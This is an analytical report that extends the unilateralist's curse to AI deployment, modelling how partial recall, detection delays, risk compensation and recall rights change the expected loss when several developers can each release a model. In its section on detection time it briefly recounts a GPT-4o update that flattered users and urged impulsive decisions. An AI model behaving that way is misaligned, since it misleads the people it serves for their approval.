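# Reversible and irreversible AI actions in models of unilateral risk-taking

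## The unilateralist's curse and the place of irreversible steps in it

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any one of its well-meaning members can take it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the standard mathematical model of the problem. The problem matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several companies now build AI models of similar strength, and each can decide alone to deploy a model, sell access to it or publish it. If such a step is a mistake, most of the companies may well see that and hold back, but one company going ahead is enough to cause the harm.

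Most of the paper's examples come from outside AI. In one invented case, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne strain of HIV. Most of them think publication too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference. In another, twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols, and one does so after the other nineteen decide against it. Other examples are real. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, which many others could have done but had not, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left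 the Manhattan Project, which continued without him.

### The model and its base numbers

Suppose $N$ actors can each take the same step. The step has a true value $V^*$, which counts its good and bad effects on everybody and does not depend on who takes it. Each actor has only an estimate of this value, $V^* + d$, where $d$ is a random error independent of everyone else's, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an error is no larger than $x$.

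Now suppose the step is harmful, so that $V^*$ is negative. An actor rightly holds back as long as the error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which means as long as $d$ is no larger than $-V^*$. The probability of that is $F(-V^*)$. Since the errors are independent, all $N$ actors hold back together with probability $F(-V^*)^N$, and the chance that at least one of them acts is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

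Bostrom and colleagues assume normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so a step worth −1 does harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in judging it. For such a step $F(1)$ is about 0.841, so a lone actor mistakenly takes it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 1 − 0.841⁴, or about 50%, with four actors, about 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. (The paper states that the probability passes 50% at four actors, but the exact figure is 49.9%.)

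The expected result of a step is its value multiplied by the probability that at least one actor takes it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives this formula in a footnote as $V^* \times P$ for actors who simply follow their own estimates. With five actors and a step worth −1, the expected loss is about 0.58, more than three times the 0.16 for a lone actor, even though each of the five is just as careful.

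The size of the harm matters as well as the number of actors. These figures follow from the same formula:

| True value of the step | Chance that a lone actor takes it | Chance that at least one of five takes it | Expected loss with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 0.42 |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 0.58 |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 0.22 |

Someone nearly always takes a mildly bad step, but the loss is small, while very bad steps are seldom taken. The bottom row is reassuring only if actors judge a very harmful step about as accurately as a mildly harmful one, and Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives a reason to doubt this for rare disasters. There is little data on them, so estimates depend heavily on each actor's own model of the risk and vary widely. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 2, the chance that at least one of five actors takes a step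 worth −2 rises to 58%, and the expected loss is 1.16.

The curse almost disappears for good steps. If the step is worth +1, the group fails to take it only when all five actors wrongly judge it harmful, which happens in about 1 in 10,000 cases.

### Why the highest estimate decides

The group acts whenever the highest of its $N$ estimates is above zero. Among AI companies, the developer with the highest estimate of the step's value therefore decides for all of them. That estimate tends to be too high. The largest of five standard normal errors averages about 1.16, so a step worth −1 will typically look slightly worthwhile to the most optimistic of five developers. Adding developers makes this worse, because the expected size of the largest error grows with the group.

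If the same five instead pool their estimates and act on the average, their errors largely cancel, and the average for a step worth −1 comes out above zero only about 1.3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a group's judgment grows more reliable as the group gets larger. The group has the same information in both cases, and the difference is whether one member can act without the rest.

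All the actors in the model want the common good and disagree only about whether the step serves it. The model does not require them to be biased, since each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But one actor's pessimism cannot stop an optimistic one from taking the step. Footnotes to the 2013 version treat selfishness and bias as separate problems that add to the curse. Someone with an optimism bias may take a harmful step even when there are no other actors. A general bias towards caution helps, but as long as a large enough error remains possible, the probability of a mistake still approaches 1 as actors are added.

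AI companies have investors and rivals, so 58% might be too low for them. It might also be too high, because it assumes that developers make independent errors. Developers run many of the same tests and read the same research, so they will tend to be wrong together. If five developers all shared the same error, they would go wrong 16% of the time, no more often than one developer alone. The base numbers are best read as an illustration of the mechanism, and the real figure for any given decision may well be some way above or below them.

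Some critics think the curse is a smaller problem than it looks. The 2016 paper itself shows that actors who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later post on the web forum LessWrong, complains that people wrongly take the curse to affect all agents, including rational ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists forces that already hold dissenters back, including conformity, lawsuits and lost funding. Those forces probably restrain a company with customers waiting for its next model less than they restrain a lone dissenter. By the same arithmetic, a group will block good steps too often when any one member can veto them.

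### Undoing a mistake

All the numbers so far come from a one-shot model in which each actor decides once, one "yes" is enough, and the result can't be undone. Once anyone acts, all of $V^*$ is realized. This fits the examples of the rabbits and the bomb design. Bostrom and colleagues say they chose examples that are probably irreversible, and that irreversibility makes the problem worse. They write that the problem remains "in a milder form" for steps that somebody can undo.

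They give brief reasons why the curse does not vanish when a step can be undone. Undoing a wrong step wastes resources. If the bad consequences are not obvious, they may arrive before anyone notices the problem. Actors who disagree may also keep undoing each other's actions, which wastes more resources. Each of these problems can arise with AI. A company that withdraws a model disrupts the customers who built products on it. A criminal may have finished an attack with the model's help before the company spots anything in its logs. One developer may pull a dangerous feature, and a rival may launch the same feature the next week.

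The four-sentence passage contains no numbers. The formula has no term for how long it takes to notice a mistake, or for how much of the harm stops once somebody reverses the step. One could legitimately include both in $V^*$ by counting only the harm that remains after the reversal, but someone would then have to work out how much to subtract. That amount will be very different for a model that a company runs in its own offices and one that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

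Any actor in the one-shot model can take the action, but when a developer offers an AI model from its own servers, usually only that developer can switch it off again. That developer also had the highest estimate of the action's value, so it may be slow to accept that it was wrong.

Armstrong goes a little further towards a test for when the curse matters. He thinks a new technology carries little risk if regulators can get rid of any problem quickly or the manufacturer can control it. In his example, a researcher's computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though others are running similar searches and this looks like a setting for the curse. The later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers, so a mistake at that point does little harm. By contrast, a large technology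 company may roll out an innovation to a great many people at once. If the product is popular but harms a large class of people, he thinks regulators are unlikely to succeed in removing it. A product can therefore be technically easy to switch off but very hard to withdraw. He says future AI calls for extra caution because it is new and under-regulated and carries a small chance of extreme harm. Like the paper he is answering, he offers no way to calculate how much a partial remedy is worth.

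### From internal use to leaked weights

AI developers face a range of possible steps, and these differ a great deal in how much anyone can take back. The key to the differences is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight*, describes a spectrum of access that runs from a company's internal use, through hosted services, to weights that anyone may download. With gated access as a separate step and leaks added at the end, it looks like this:

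| Step | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company that built it, including in tests | The developer | The model itself, by ceasing to run it |
| Gated access | A vetted list of outside users | The developer or its cloud partner | Access, for one user or for all of them |
| API deployment | The general public, through the developer's service | The developer or its cloud partner | Access, though for far more users |
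| Open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Everyone who downloads them | Nothing that people have already copied |
| Leak | Whoever obtains a copy, and anyone they pass it to | The developer and the holders of the copy | Its own service, but not the copy |

An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. API users never receive the weights, and users with gated access normally don't either. The main difference is who is allowed to use the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, shows why a developer might prefer gated access. Releasing the newest model only to defenders leaves attackers one generation behind while the defenders get to work, whereas a public release gives it to both groups. The study's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the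 AI company Anthropic.

Recall means withdrawing a model, or access to it, after the step is taken. It is possible, at least in principle, for the top three rows of the table. Zhang points out that a developer that keeps the weights can update its safety filters, cut off users, watch for misuse or shut the whole system down, but can do none of this to a model once people have downloaded it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight release as "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. The developer can issue a corrected version, but this helps only where the people running the old one choose to install it. The framework's account carries some weight because one of the two organisations that wrote it, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models itself.

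Unlike the other steps in the table, a leak is not a developer's decision. It is better treated as a risk attached to every step above open-weight release, including internal use, because someone might steal weights stored on a server. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that weights will remain secure. An employee who publishes the weights out of a sincere belief that this benefits the world is a unilateralist in the sense of the 2016 paper, which discusses Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers in similar terms. Theft for profit does not fit that definition, although it is just as irreversible.

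Withdrawing a model also does not undo its effects. If a user has already obtained working attack code through an API, they still have it after their account is closed. Hosted access therefore falls somewhere between a step that can be reversed without loss and the one-shot model, but its exact position can't be determined from the 2016 paper's "milder form". How much of the expected loss of 0.58 remains when a developer can withdraw the model only partly and after a delay? For which AI decisions can so little be withdrawn that the one-shot figure applies unchanged?

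## Calculating the cost of a mistake that can be partly undone

When nobody can take a step back, five developers facing a step worth −1 lose 0.58 on average. To see how much of that loss remains when somebody can, suppose for now that the prospect of recall changes nobody's decision. The chance that at least one developer goes ahead then stays at 58%, and we only need to work out what the mistake costs once a developer has made it. (In practice, developers may well take more risks if they expect to be able to withdraw a model.)

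To calculate the cost of a mistake that can be partly undone, we need to know how soon the error shows, how long recall then takes, how much of the harm recall stops, and what undoing the step costs. David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology, gave nearly the same list in 1980. He called a decision "highly corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage, which they can remove quickly and at small expense. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes this definition but doubts that anyone can apply it to a really new technology.

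### How soon the error shows and how long recall takes

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows how long it can take to detect and reverse a mistake. The update, to the model GPT-4o, made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. The error therefore took about three days to detect, and the full reversal took about two more.

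Few mistakes will be as easy to notice as this one, which appeared in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If a model instead gave criminals useful help, they would have no reason to report it.

Detection time runs until the people who can recall the model accept that releasing it was a mistake, which may be long after somebody first notices a problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and its other results looked good, so it went ahead.

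Economists disagree about how errors are discovered. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harm is discovered only through use. In his model, if a fifth of the economy adopts a harmful technology, the harm has a 20% chance of being discovered before the next decision, and with full adoption it is always discovered. A small trial therefore does less damage than a full launch but is also less likely to reveal the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Both assumptions probably apply to AI in part. Laboratory tests can find a model's ability to write attack code before anyone outside the laboratory has used the model, but they are unlikely to find every way in which millions of people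 will misuse it.

### Three meanings of "undo"

Undoing a step can mean ending access to the model, ending the harm, or restoring the earlier state, and how much of the harm stops depends on which one people mean. Access ends when nobody can send the model another request. The harm ends only when people also stop doing damage with what they already got from the model. Restoring the earlier state means returning the world roughly to how it was before the launch. OpenAI ended access to the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and most of the harm probably stopped with it. But the rollback would not have restored the job of a user who quit on the model's advice that weekend.

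*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) gives a definition that helps to keep these meanings apart. The paper is about strategy for the effective altruism movement, but the definition is general. The reversibility of leaving state A for state B is one divided by the direct cost of returning to A. If return is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero.

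How reversible a launch is then depends on the choice of A. A developer that hosts a model can easily return to a world in which the public cannot use it, but it may be impossible to return to a world in which no criminal has the attack code that the model wrote. To assess a company's claim that a deployment is reversible, one needs to know which state the company could return to.

Schubert and Garfinkel's measure of reversibility has no term for time. Two decisions count as equally reversible if they cost the same to undo, even if one mistake becomes apparent in a week and the other in five years. Schubert and Garfinkel add that being able to reverse a decision is useless if nobody can learn more about its value.

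### The residual share of a steady harm

The residual share, φ, is the fraction of a mistake's full cost that society still bears when recall is possible. The formula below is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

Suppose that a mistaken step does harm at a steady rate of $h$ a year from the day of launch, after subtracting whatever good it does. Harm counts for less the later it comes, because people discount the future and because models become obsolete. Let its weight fall at a decay rate of $\rho$ a year, so that harm at time $t$ has the weight $e^{-\rho t}$. Without recall, the full cost is

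$$C = \int_0^\infty h\,e^{-\rho t}\,dt = \frac{h}{\rho}$$

Suppose the error becomes apparent at time $T$ and recall takes a further time $\ell$. At the moment of recall, a share $e^{-\rho(T+\ell)}$ of the full cost $C$ is still to come. Recall prevents a fraction $r$ of this remaining harm, the recoverable share, so it reduces the cost by $r\,e^{-\rho(T+\ell)}\,C$.

Nobody knows $T$ in advance. The simplest assumption is that an undetected error is equally likely to show in any given week, at a detection rate of $\delta$ a year, which makes the average time to detection $1/\delta$. The average of $e^{-\rho T}$ is then $\delta/(\delta+\rho)$, and the residual share is

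$$\varphi = 1 - r\,e^{-\rho\ell}\,\frac{\delta}{\delta+\rho}$$

This example assumes that recall is immediate and that the decay rate is 0.5 a year, so half of the full cost falls within about the first 17 months. If errors take a month on average to show, $\delta$ is 12 and the fraction is 12/12.5, or 0.96. With $r$ at 0.9, φ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.96, or about 0.14. The last column of the table multiplies φ by the one-shot loss of 0.58.

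| Average time to detection | Part of the continuing harm that recall stops (r) | Residual share (φ) | Expected loss with five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| One year | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| One month | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Any | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |

With good recall, five developers lose 0.08 (top row), half of the 0.16 that a lone developer loses without recall. Good recall can therefore more than make up for having five developers who can each act alone instead of one. The two effects cancel out at a residual share of about 0.27. If detection takes a year, or if recall cannot reach half the harm, five developers with recall still do worse than one without it.

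Faster detection and response cannot lower φ below $1-r$, because that part of the harm continues after recall. With $r$ at 0.5, cutting detection time from a month to a day lowers φ only from 0.52 to about 0.50. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a similar result for a single AI agent. When the agent's actions would cause irreversible harm, neither reviewing them nor being able to undo them can substitute for preventing them.

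For the same reason, a few days' delay in recall matters little when the harm is steady. The five days OpenAI needed from launch to full rollback would account for less than 1% of the full cost at this decay rate. A three-month delay matters more, raising the 0.14 in the top row to 0.24.

The recoverable share, $r$, is harder to estimate than it looks, because withdrawing a model stops the good it does as well as the harm. Suppose a model does 3 units of harm a year and 2 units of good, for a net harm of 1. Withdrawing it stops 80% of the harm, or 2.4 units, but also all of the good. The net saving is 0.4 units, so $r$ is 0.4 rather than 0.8. If withdrawal stopped only 60% of the harm, it would make things worse. That could happen if honest customers lose the model while criminals keep what they took from it or move to another model that serves them as well.

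Some mistakes may also go undetected forever. If one in five is never detected and the rest take a month to detect on average, φ in the top row rises from 0.14 to 0.31. An average detection time calculated from past incidents leaves out undetected mistakes, since nobody has recorded them.

The two economic models are special cases of the same calculation. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster reveals that the new technology does continuing damage, and each sector of the economy that uses it tries to switch back. With probability η (eta), a sector is stuck with it. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The other sectors switch back at once, so the residual share of the damage is η. A 10% chance of being stuck with all of the harm has the same expected harm as the certainty of being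 stuck with a tenth of it.

Gans makes the opposite simplification in the reversible version of his model. He assumes that recall works perfectly but that society bears one full period of harm before it can react. With two periods, full adoption and a discount factor of 0.9 on the second period, the residual share is 1/1.9, or 0.53. Hosted AI models seem to have both slow detection and incomplete recovery.

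Acemoglu and Lensman also let the damage grow as the technology improves, in which case φ alone is not enough to judge a step. Suppose the harm grows by 30% a year, continuously compounded, so that the effective decay rate is 0.2 instead of 0.5. For detection in a year and $r$ at 0.9, φ drops from 0.40 to 0.25, but the full cost $C$ rises from $2h$ to $5h$, so the remaining cost rises from $0.8h$ to $1.25h$.

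### What undoing the step costs

Recall has a price of its own. Let $K$ be the one-off cost of carrying it out. The developer pays it only if the error shows, and only at the time of recall, so its expected discounted value is $K$ multiplied by the same factor as before:

$$\text{Expected cost of the mistake} = \varphi C + K\,e^{-\rho\ell}\,\frac{\delta}{\delta+\rho}$$

If $K$ is a tenth of the full cost, this adds about 0.10 to the 0.14 in the top row, and the expected loss with five developers rises from 0.08 to 0.13.

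Schubert and Garfinkel's definition counts the direct cost of switching back but not the opportunity cost of no longer being in the new state. If a developed national park has to become wilderness again, the direct cost includes demolishing buildings and replanting trees but not the lost tax revenue from displaced businesses. Similarly, $K$ should include the work of moving customers to another system and the damage when their products suddenly stop working. It should not include the benefits that users would have kept getting from the model, because the net harm $h$ already accounts for them.

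Once the error is apparent, recall is worthwhile only if its cost, $K$, is less than $rC$, the harm it would still prevent. If the harm is steady and $K$ is fixed, this test gives the same answer whenever the error appears, because the harm still to come is always the same. But $K$ is unlikely to stay fixed. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding to incidents with hosted models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expect it to rise as more users come to depend on a model and use it for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, so neither had built up many dependent users. Suppose $K$ starts at zero and grows by $0.3C$ for each year that a model is in use. After three years it reaches $0.9C$, which equals the harm that recall could prevent if $r = 0.9$. After that, correcting a known mistake would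 be worse for society than leaving it in place. A developer may decide against recall sooner, because it bears much of $K$ but only a small part of the harm.

A milder measure can be a better form of recall than a full shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues describe several, such as filtering the model's answers, limiting how many requests users can send or banning certain uses. Each has its own $r$ and $K$. In an invented example, a filter that stops 60% of the net harm at a cost of 0.02 saves 0.58 of the full cost at the time of recall, while a shutdown that stops 90% at a cost of 0.35 saves only 0.55. The cost of a shutdown can be that high, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown might even lead to deaths. They suggest arranging fallback systems for customers in advance, which lowers $K$, and triggering some restrictions automatically, which shortens the lag.

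The formula leaves out the cost of monitoring because a developer pays it whether or not a step was a mistake. It also has no term for false alarms. A developer that reacts to every warning sign will catch errors sooner but will sometimes withdraw a model that was doing good.

Croy's objection applies to all of these inputs. He points out that in 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, or how much damage the pollution would do. He argues that advice to prefer the decision that is easiest to correct is useless to someone who cannot measure how easy correction will be. Still, he thinks prediction is possible to varying degrees, and notes that people could foresee the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the first cars.

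The AI inputs also differ in how easily they can be estimated. A developer can rehearse and time a shutdown, and ask customers what an interruption would cost them. It will know much less about how quickly an unfamiliar kind of misuse would become apparent. Even with rough ranges, the developer can use the formula to find which uncertainty matters. Varying the lag from a day to a week barely changes φ, but varying $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers φ from 0.52 to 0.14, so the developer should find out more about $r$ first.

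### Catastrophes that happen all at once

When a mistake causes steady harm, the developer has time to notice the harm and prevent the rest of it. Other mistakes do no harm until they lead to a single disaster, such as an attack on a power grid. The cost then depends on whether the developer recalls the AI before the disaster happens.

Let the disaster arrive at a rate of χ (chi) a year. The race ends when the disaster happens, when the developer recalls the model, or when the danger passes because the model is obsolete. For this calculation, treat the whole of $\rho$ as the rate at which the danger passes. If recall is immediate once the error shows and removes the danger completely, the chance that the disaster comes first is its share of the three rates:

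$$\frac{\chi}{\chi+\delta+\rho}$$

If χ is 0.1 a year, $\rho$ is 0.5 and detection takes a month on average, the chance is 0.1/12.6, or about 0.8%. If detection takes a year on average, the chance is about 6%. If nothing reveals the error beforehand, $\delta$ is zero and the chance is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%.

Delay matters much more here than for a steady harm. If recall takes a month after detection, the chance of disaster doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%. Incomplete recall matters even more. If a tenth of the danger remains, perhaps because a few people kept a copy of the model, the chance rises to about 2.7%.

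Recall cannot reduce the loss from a disaster that is itself the first sign of error. The whole loss has happened before anyone knows that the step was a mistake, however quickly the developer can switch the model off. Suppose the entire value of −1 in the base example comes from a 17% chance of a disaster worth −6. If the error shows within a month on average, recall cuts the expected loss with five developers from 0.58 to about 0.03. If the disaster comes without warning, the loss stays at 0.58, as in the one-shot model, though switching the model off afterwards may prevent a second disaster. A company rule that allows recall only after confirmed harm has the same effect as a lack of warning, even if staff saw the danger coming.

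A disaster may become unavoidable long before it happens. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, include this delay in a general model of risky experiments. A planner increases a quantity, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, without knowing the threshold that triggers a catastrophe. The catastrophe follows after a random delay, and the planner can observe it but not the trigger. They compare this to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back after the first crack for as long as the ice holds, although the planner gets no such warning.

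For an AI model, χ should therefore be the rate at which users trigger disasters, not the rate at which disasters happen. If an attacker gets everything he needs from a model in January and strikes in September, the developer can't prevent the attack by closing his account in March.

The delay also makes a period without disaster weak evidence of safety. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past experiments have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past". Suppose this probability is 20% on the day a developer withdraws a model, and a triggered disaster takes a year on average to happen. The probability falls only to about 19% after a month with no disaster, and to about 3% after two years. Gans's model has no such delay, so if everyone adopts a technology in the first period and no harm shows, the planner can be certain that it is safe.

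Whether a high legacy is a reason for recall depends on what recall can still achieve. Liski and Salanié find that as the legacy rises, the best policy becomes more cautious if pulling back would greatly reduce the damage. It becomes less cautious if pulling back would do little, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. Recalling a hosted model would help if the attacker still needed it to carry out the attack, but not if he already had a finished weapon.

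## Allowing for how the chance of recall changes developers' decisions

Good recall cuts the expected loss with five developers from 0.58 to 0.08, but only if they launch no more often than before. They probably will launch more often, because a developer that can withdraw a model risks less by releasing it and can reasonably do so on weaker evidence. Developers would then make more mistakes, though each would do less harm.

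The extra risk is worth taking for a single decision-maker, and Gans calculates how much to accept. Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if harmful, damage of 11 as well, for a net value of −10. The second period counts for 0.9 of the first. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at once is best only while the chance of harm is below 5%. If society can drop the technology after one period, full adoption is best up to a 16% chance. (The formula printed in the 2024 draft gives 19%, because it has a minus sign where the planner's payoff implies a plus.) However, Gans has one planner deciding for everybody, and the result can be different when five developers decide separately.

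### Cheaper and more frequent mistakes

In an invented example, a step is equally likely to be good, with a value of +1, or bad, with a value of −10. Five developers each test the step and get a number, $x$, which is +1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent. Each developer calculates the step's expected value from its own result and acts if that value is positive.

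A result of $x$ multiplies the odds that the step is good by $e^{2x}$. When the residual share is φ, a bad step costs $10\varphi$, so a developer acts if $e^{2x}$ is greater than $10\varphi$, or

$$x > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(10\varphi)$$

Without recall, φ is 1 and a developer has to be 91% sure that the step is good. If detection takes a month and the recoverable share is 0.9, φ is 0.136 and the developer only has to be 58% sure. The last column of the table averages over good and bad steps.

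| Residual share (φ) | How sure a developer must be | Someone takes a bad step | Expected loss if the step is bad | Nobody takes a good step | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 7.6% | 0.76 | 5.5% | 0.09 |
| 0.52 | 84% | 15.9% | 0.83 | 1.5% | 0.08 |
| 0.136 | 58% | 48.5% | 0.66 | 0.03% | 0.17 |

Good recall (bottom row) reduces the harm of each mistake by 86%, but mistakes become more than six times as frequent, so the expected loss on bad steps falls by only about 13%. If the developers had still demanded to be 91% sure, the loss would have fallen to 0.10.

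The developers are still better off overall, because the average result rises from 0.09 to 0.17. About a third of this gain comes from missing fewer good steps, and the rest comes from losing less on bad ones.

With mediocre recall (middle row), the five developers are slightly worse off than with no recall. Each mistake does about half as much harm, but they make slightly more than twice as many. In this example, recall improves their average result only when φ is below about 0.32. A lone developer gains from any improvement in recall, and its average result rises from 0.14 without recall to 0.20 and then 0.32. The five do worse because at least one of them was already very likely to take a good step, so when they all lower their standards, they add few good steps and many bad ones.

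These figures depend on how often the chance of recall would change a developer's decision. If most steps were obviously good or obviously bad, recall would change few decisions. A company that would launch anyway, because a rival is about to, can't launch more often just because recall is possible, so better recall only reduces the harm.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a similar pattern in a model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. A more capable version is likelier to win the race but also likelier to cause a disaster that hurts both. Making a given version safer reduces its risk directly, but it can also lead a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have avoided, so total risk sometimes rises. Once the technology is safe enough, any further safety improvement reduces total risk.

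Taking more risk in response to added safety is called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from moral hazard, where someone takes more risk because others will bear the harm. The developers in the worked example launch more even though they care about everyone. A real company bears only part of the harm it causes, so moral hazard would lead it to take still more risk.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises Hedlund's review from 2000, which found risk compensation in some contexts and not in others. It depended on whether people could see the safety measure, what effect they thought it had, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they had. By these criteria, a developer with a rollback system is a likely candidate for risk compensation, because it knows the system exists, believes it works, has commercial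 reasons to launch and controls the launch. But the research on risk compensation is almost entirely about personal injury and health, so it gives little indication of the size of the effect in companies.

Developers might also take bigger steps because they can recall a model, a possibility the example leaves out. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, imagines a rock climber who is certain to fall sooner or later. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher, so she falls further. The argument depends on the fall being certain. If recall works well enough to prevent the equivalent of a fall, developers are better off with it. However, a developer that withdrew three small models without trouble may have learned little about whether it could withdraw a much more capable one.

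### Overestimating recall

So far the developers have known how much they could undo. Suppose instead that they believe φ is 0.136 when it is 0.52. They still take a bad step 48.5% of the time, but each one causes a loss of 5.2 instead of 1.36. The expected loss on bad steps rises to about 2.5, more than three times the loss when developers know they can't undo anything. The average result is −0.76, so the developers would do better by never acting.

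Developers would reach that point without a gross error if they expected recall to stop 90% of the continuing harm and it stopped only half.

Developers' beliefs about recall can also raise the expected loss when they are right on average, because developers will disagree about how well recall works and those who overestimate it will launch more readily. Suppose that φ is really 0.52 and that each developer is equally likely to put it at 0.136 or 0.904, so their estimates average out to the true figure. Somebody then takes a bad step 31% of the time, and the expected loss is 1.6, nearly twice the 0.83 when all five developers know the true figure. About seven in eight of the developers who wrongly go ahead put φ at 0.136.

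The most optimistic developer may therefore overestimate how good the step is, how easily it could reverse the step, or both. Either error makes a launch more likely, so a developer that has just decided to launch has reason to doubt both estimates.

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, derives the general result that, when agents start from different beliefs, an agent who picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. The same mechanism leads agents to overestimate their control over the outcome. For a developer, the ability to recall a model is an example of such control.

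People do not seem to allow for the fact that overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as though they were unaware of this and were too optimistic about the options they chose. The overestimate exists before the choice, so the effect doesn't require wishful thinking afterward.

One remedy is for all developers to use the same estimate of φ, perhaps from an outside body that has timed shutdowns and studied what remained in circulation after earlier withdrawals. This would prevent a developer from launching just because it was the most optimistic about its own recall system. The shared estimate could still be wrong, in which case all five developers would make the same error.

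### Who can undo the step

When only the developer that took a step can undo it, whoever was most convinced that the step was good decides whether to reverse it. A developer that was 91% sure at launch started from odds of 10 to 1 that the step was good. It needs evidence ten times as strong to reach the same level of doubt as an observer who began at even odds. If that evidence takes a year to build up instead of a month, φ rises from 0.14 to 0.40 on the earlier assumptions, however fast the shutdown itself is.

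A developer that launched at 58%, relying on recall, should in theory need much less persuading. Van den Steen's model gives a reason to doubt this, because its agents attribute success to their own choice of action and failure to outside factors. If criminals misuse a new AI model, its developer may well blame the criminals' unusual skill or a customer's poor security and keep the model running.

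Letting anybody undo a step creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. They show that spoiling is mathematically the same as the unilateralist's curse with the sign reversed. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four support.

The base numbers also apply to recall. Suppose that a step worth +1 is already in place, and that any of five outsiders, each judging with a standard normal error, can have it withdrawn. At least one of them will wrongly think it harmful 58% of the time, and the group will then lose the step. The group almost never missed such a step when any of five people could launch it. Bad steps, however, hardly ever survive. Losing good steps this often may be acceptable if a mistaken withdrawal is brief and does little harm, but the harm is much greater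 if hospitals or power companies rely on the model.

A majority vote does better in both directions. If withdrawal requires three of the five votes, the voters wrongly withdraw a step worth +1 about 3% of the time and wrongly keep a step worth −1 equally often. These figures assume that the voters judge independently. A vote takes time, which matters if a disaster could happen in the meantime. A sensible compromise might be to let one outsider suspend a model for a few days and require a majority vote to extend the suspension.

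It also matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take a step can leave out people who chose not to acquire that ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. A recall panel made up only of companies with a comparable model would likewise exclude a company that had refused to build one. They also question whether an actor should get a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

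One developer's recall also does not stop a rival from taking the same step. In the worked example with φ at 0.136, each developer has a 12% chance of misjudging a bad step as worth taking. After one developer withdraws, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the other four would have taken the step as well. This is the costly tug-of-war that the 2016 paper mentions. Each round brings new harm before detection and the expense of another recall. A developer that publishes its reasons for withdrawing gives its rivals evidence and should lower that 41%. A developer that expects a rival to take the step anyway has less reason to withdraw, because it would lose its customers and prevent little harm.

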